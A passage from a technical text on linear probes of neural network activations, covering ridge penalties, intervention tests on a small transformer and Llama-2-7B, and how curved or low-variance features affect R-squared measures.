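where $\operatorname{cov}(v,y)$ is the covariance between the component and the label and $\delta$ is the ridge parameter. Even a component unrelated to the label has a small covariance with it by chance, typically about $\sigma_v\sigma_y/\sqrt n$ for a label with standard deviation $\sigma_y$. Without a penalty, the weight is then about $\sigma_y/(\sigma_v\sqrt n)$, which grows without limit as the component's variance shrinks. The penalty prevents this.

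Large probe weights also make interventions small. Changing the probe's output by one unit requires moving the activations by only $1/\lVert w\rVert$, which may be far too little to affect later layers.

Emneby and colleagues tested three ways of choosing directions in two models. The first model was a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states, and the labels were the probabilities of those states. The second was Llama-2-7B, and the label was a person's year of birth. For Llama, they replaced the activation along a direction with its value for another person and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. The third method, distributed alignment search, fits directions to make such interventions work.

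| Model and method | Decoding error | Intervention error | Angle to alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, no penalty | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 90° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.004 | 0.0020 | 29° |
| Small transformer, alignment search | 0.003 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, no penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Llama-2-7B, alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

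In both models, the probe without a penalty decoded its training examples best, but intervening with it barely changed the output. On Llama, its intervention error was the same as with no intervention. The problem was also visible in its decoding error on held-out Llama examples, which rose to 0.38, against 0.28 for the ridge probe. In the small transformer, the probe without a penalty still decoded new sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, so held-out decoding error did not reveal the problem.

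Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty that gave the best intervention results, and they recommend choosing it this way rather than by decoding accuracy. The formula explains why probes without a penalty go wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that a ridge probe finds a direction the model uses. A successful intervention is evidence that the model uses the direction, but isn't by itself evidence that the model learned it.

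### Low-variance and curved features

A direction can affect a model's output and still account for very little variance. In Llama-2-7B, the direction that worked best for year of birth had a variance of 8.3, while the largest principal component had a variance of 25,570. The useful direction could therefore add at most 0.03% to a reverse $R^2$, and spectral concentration for this single label would measure only the largest component. Both measurements can miss features that interventions detect.

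When a feature is curved, forward and reverse $R^2$ can depend on how the researcher labels it. Suppose a network represents an angle $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ on a circle. If the label is the angle as a number from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, forward $R^2$ is $6/\pi^2$, or 0.61, and reverse $R^2$ is $3/\pi^2$, or 0.30. If the labels are $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, both scores are 1 for the same network.

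How the factors are encoded can decide which network appears better. Kutluozen and colleagues compared a trained DINOv3 with an untrained network on 3D Shapes, where several factors are hues on a colour wheel. The trained network's reverse $R^2$ was 0.56 lower than the untrained network's when they encoded hues as points on a circle, but 0.08 higher when they numbered the hues in order.

Curvature can also make a decoder fail a test of generalisation. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* gives the example of a decoder trained to separate the top of a ring from the bottom using only the left half. The decoder also works on the right half if the ring lies in a plane. If the ring bends through further dimensions, the decoder may fail there, even though each point on the ring still corresponds to exactly one angle.
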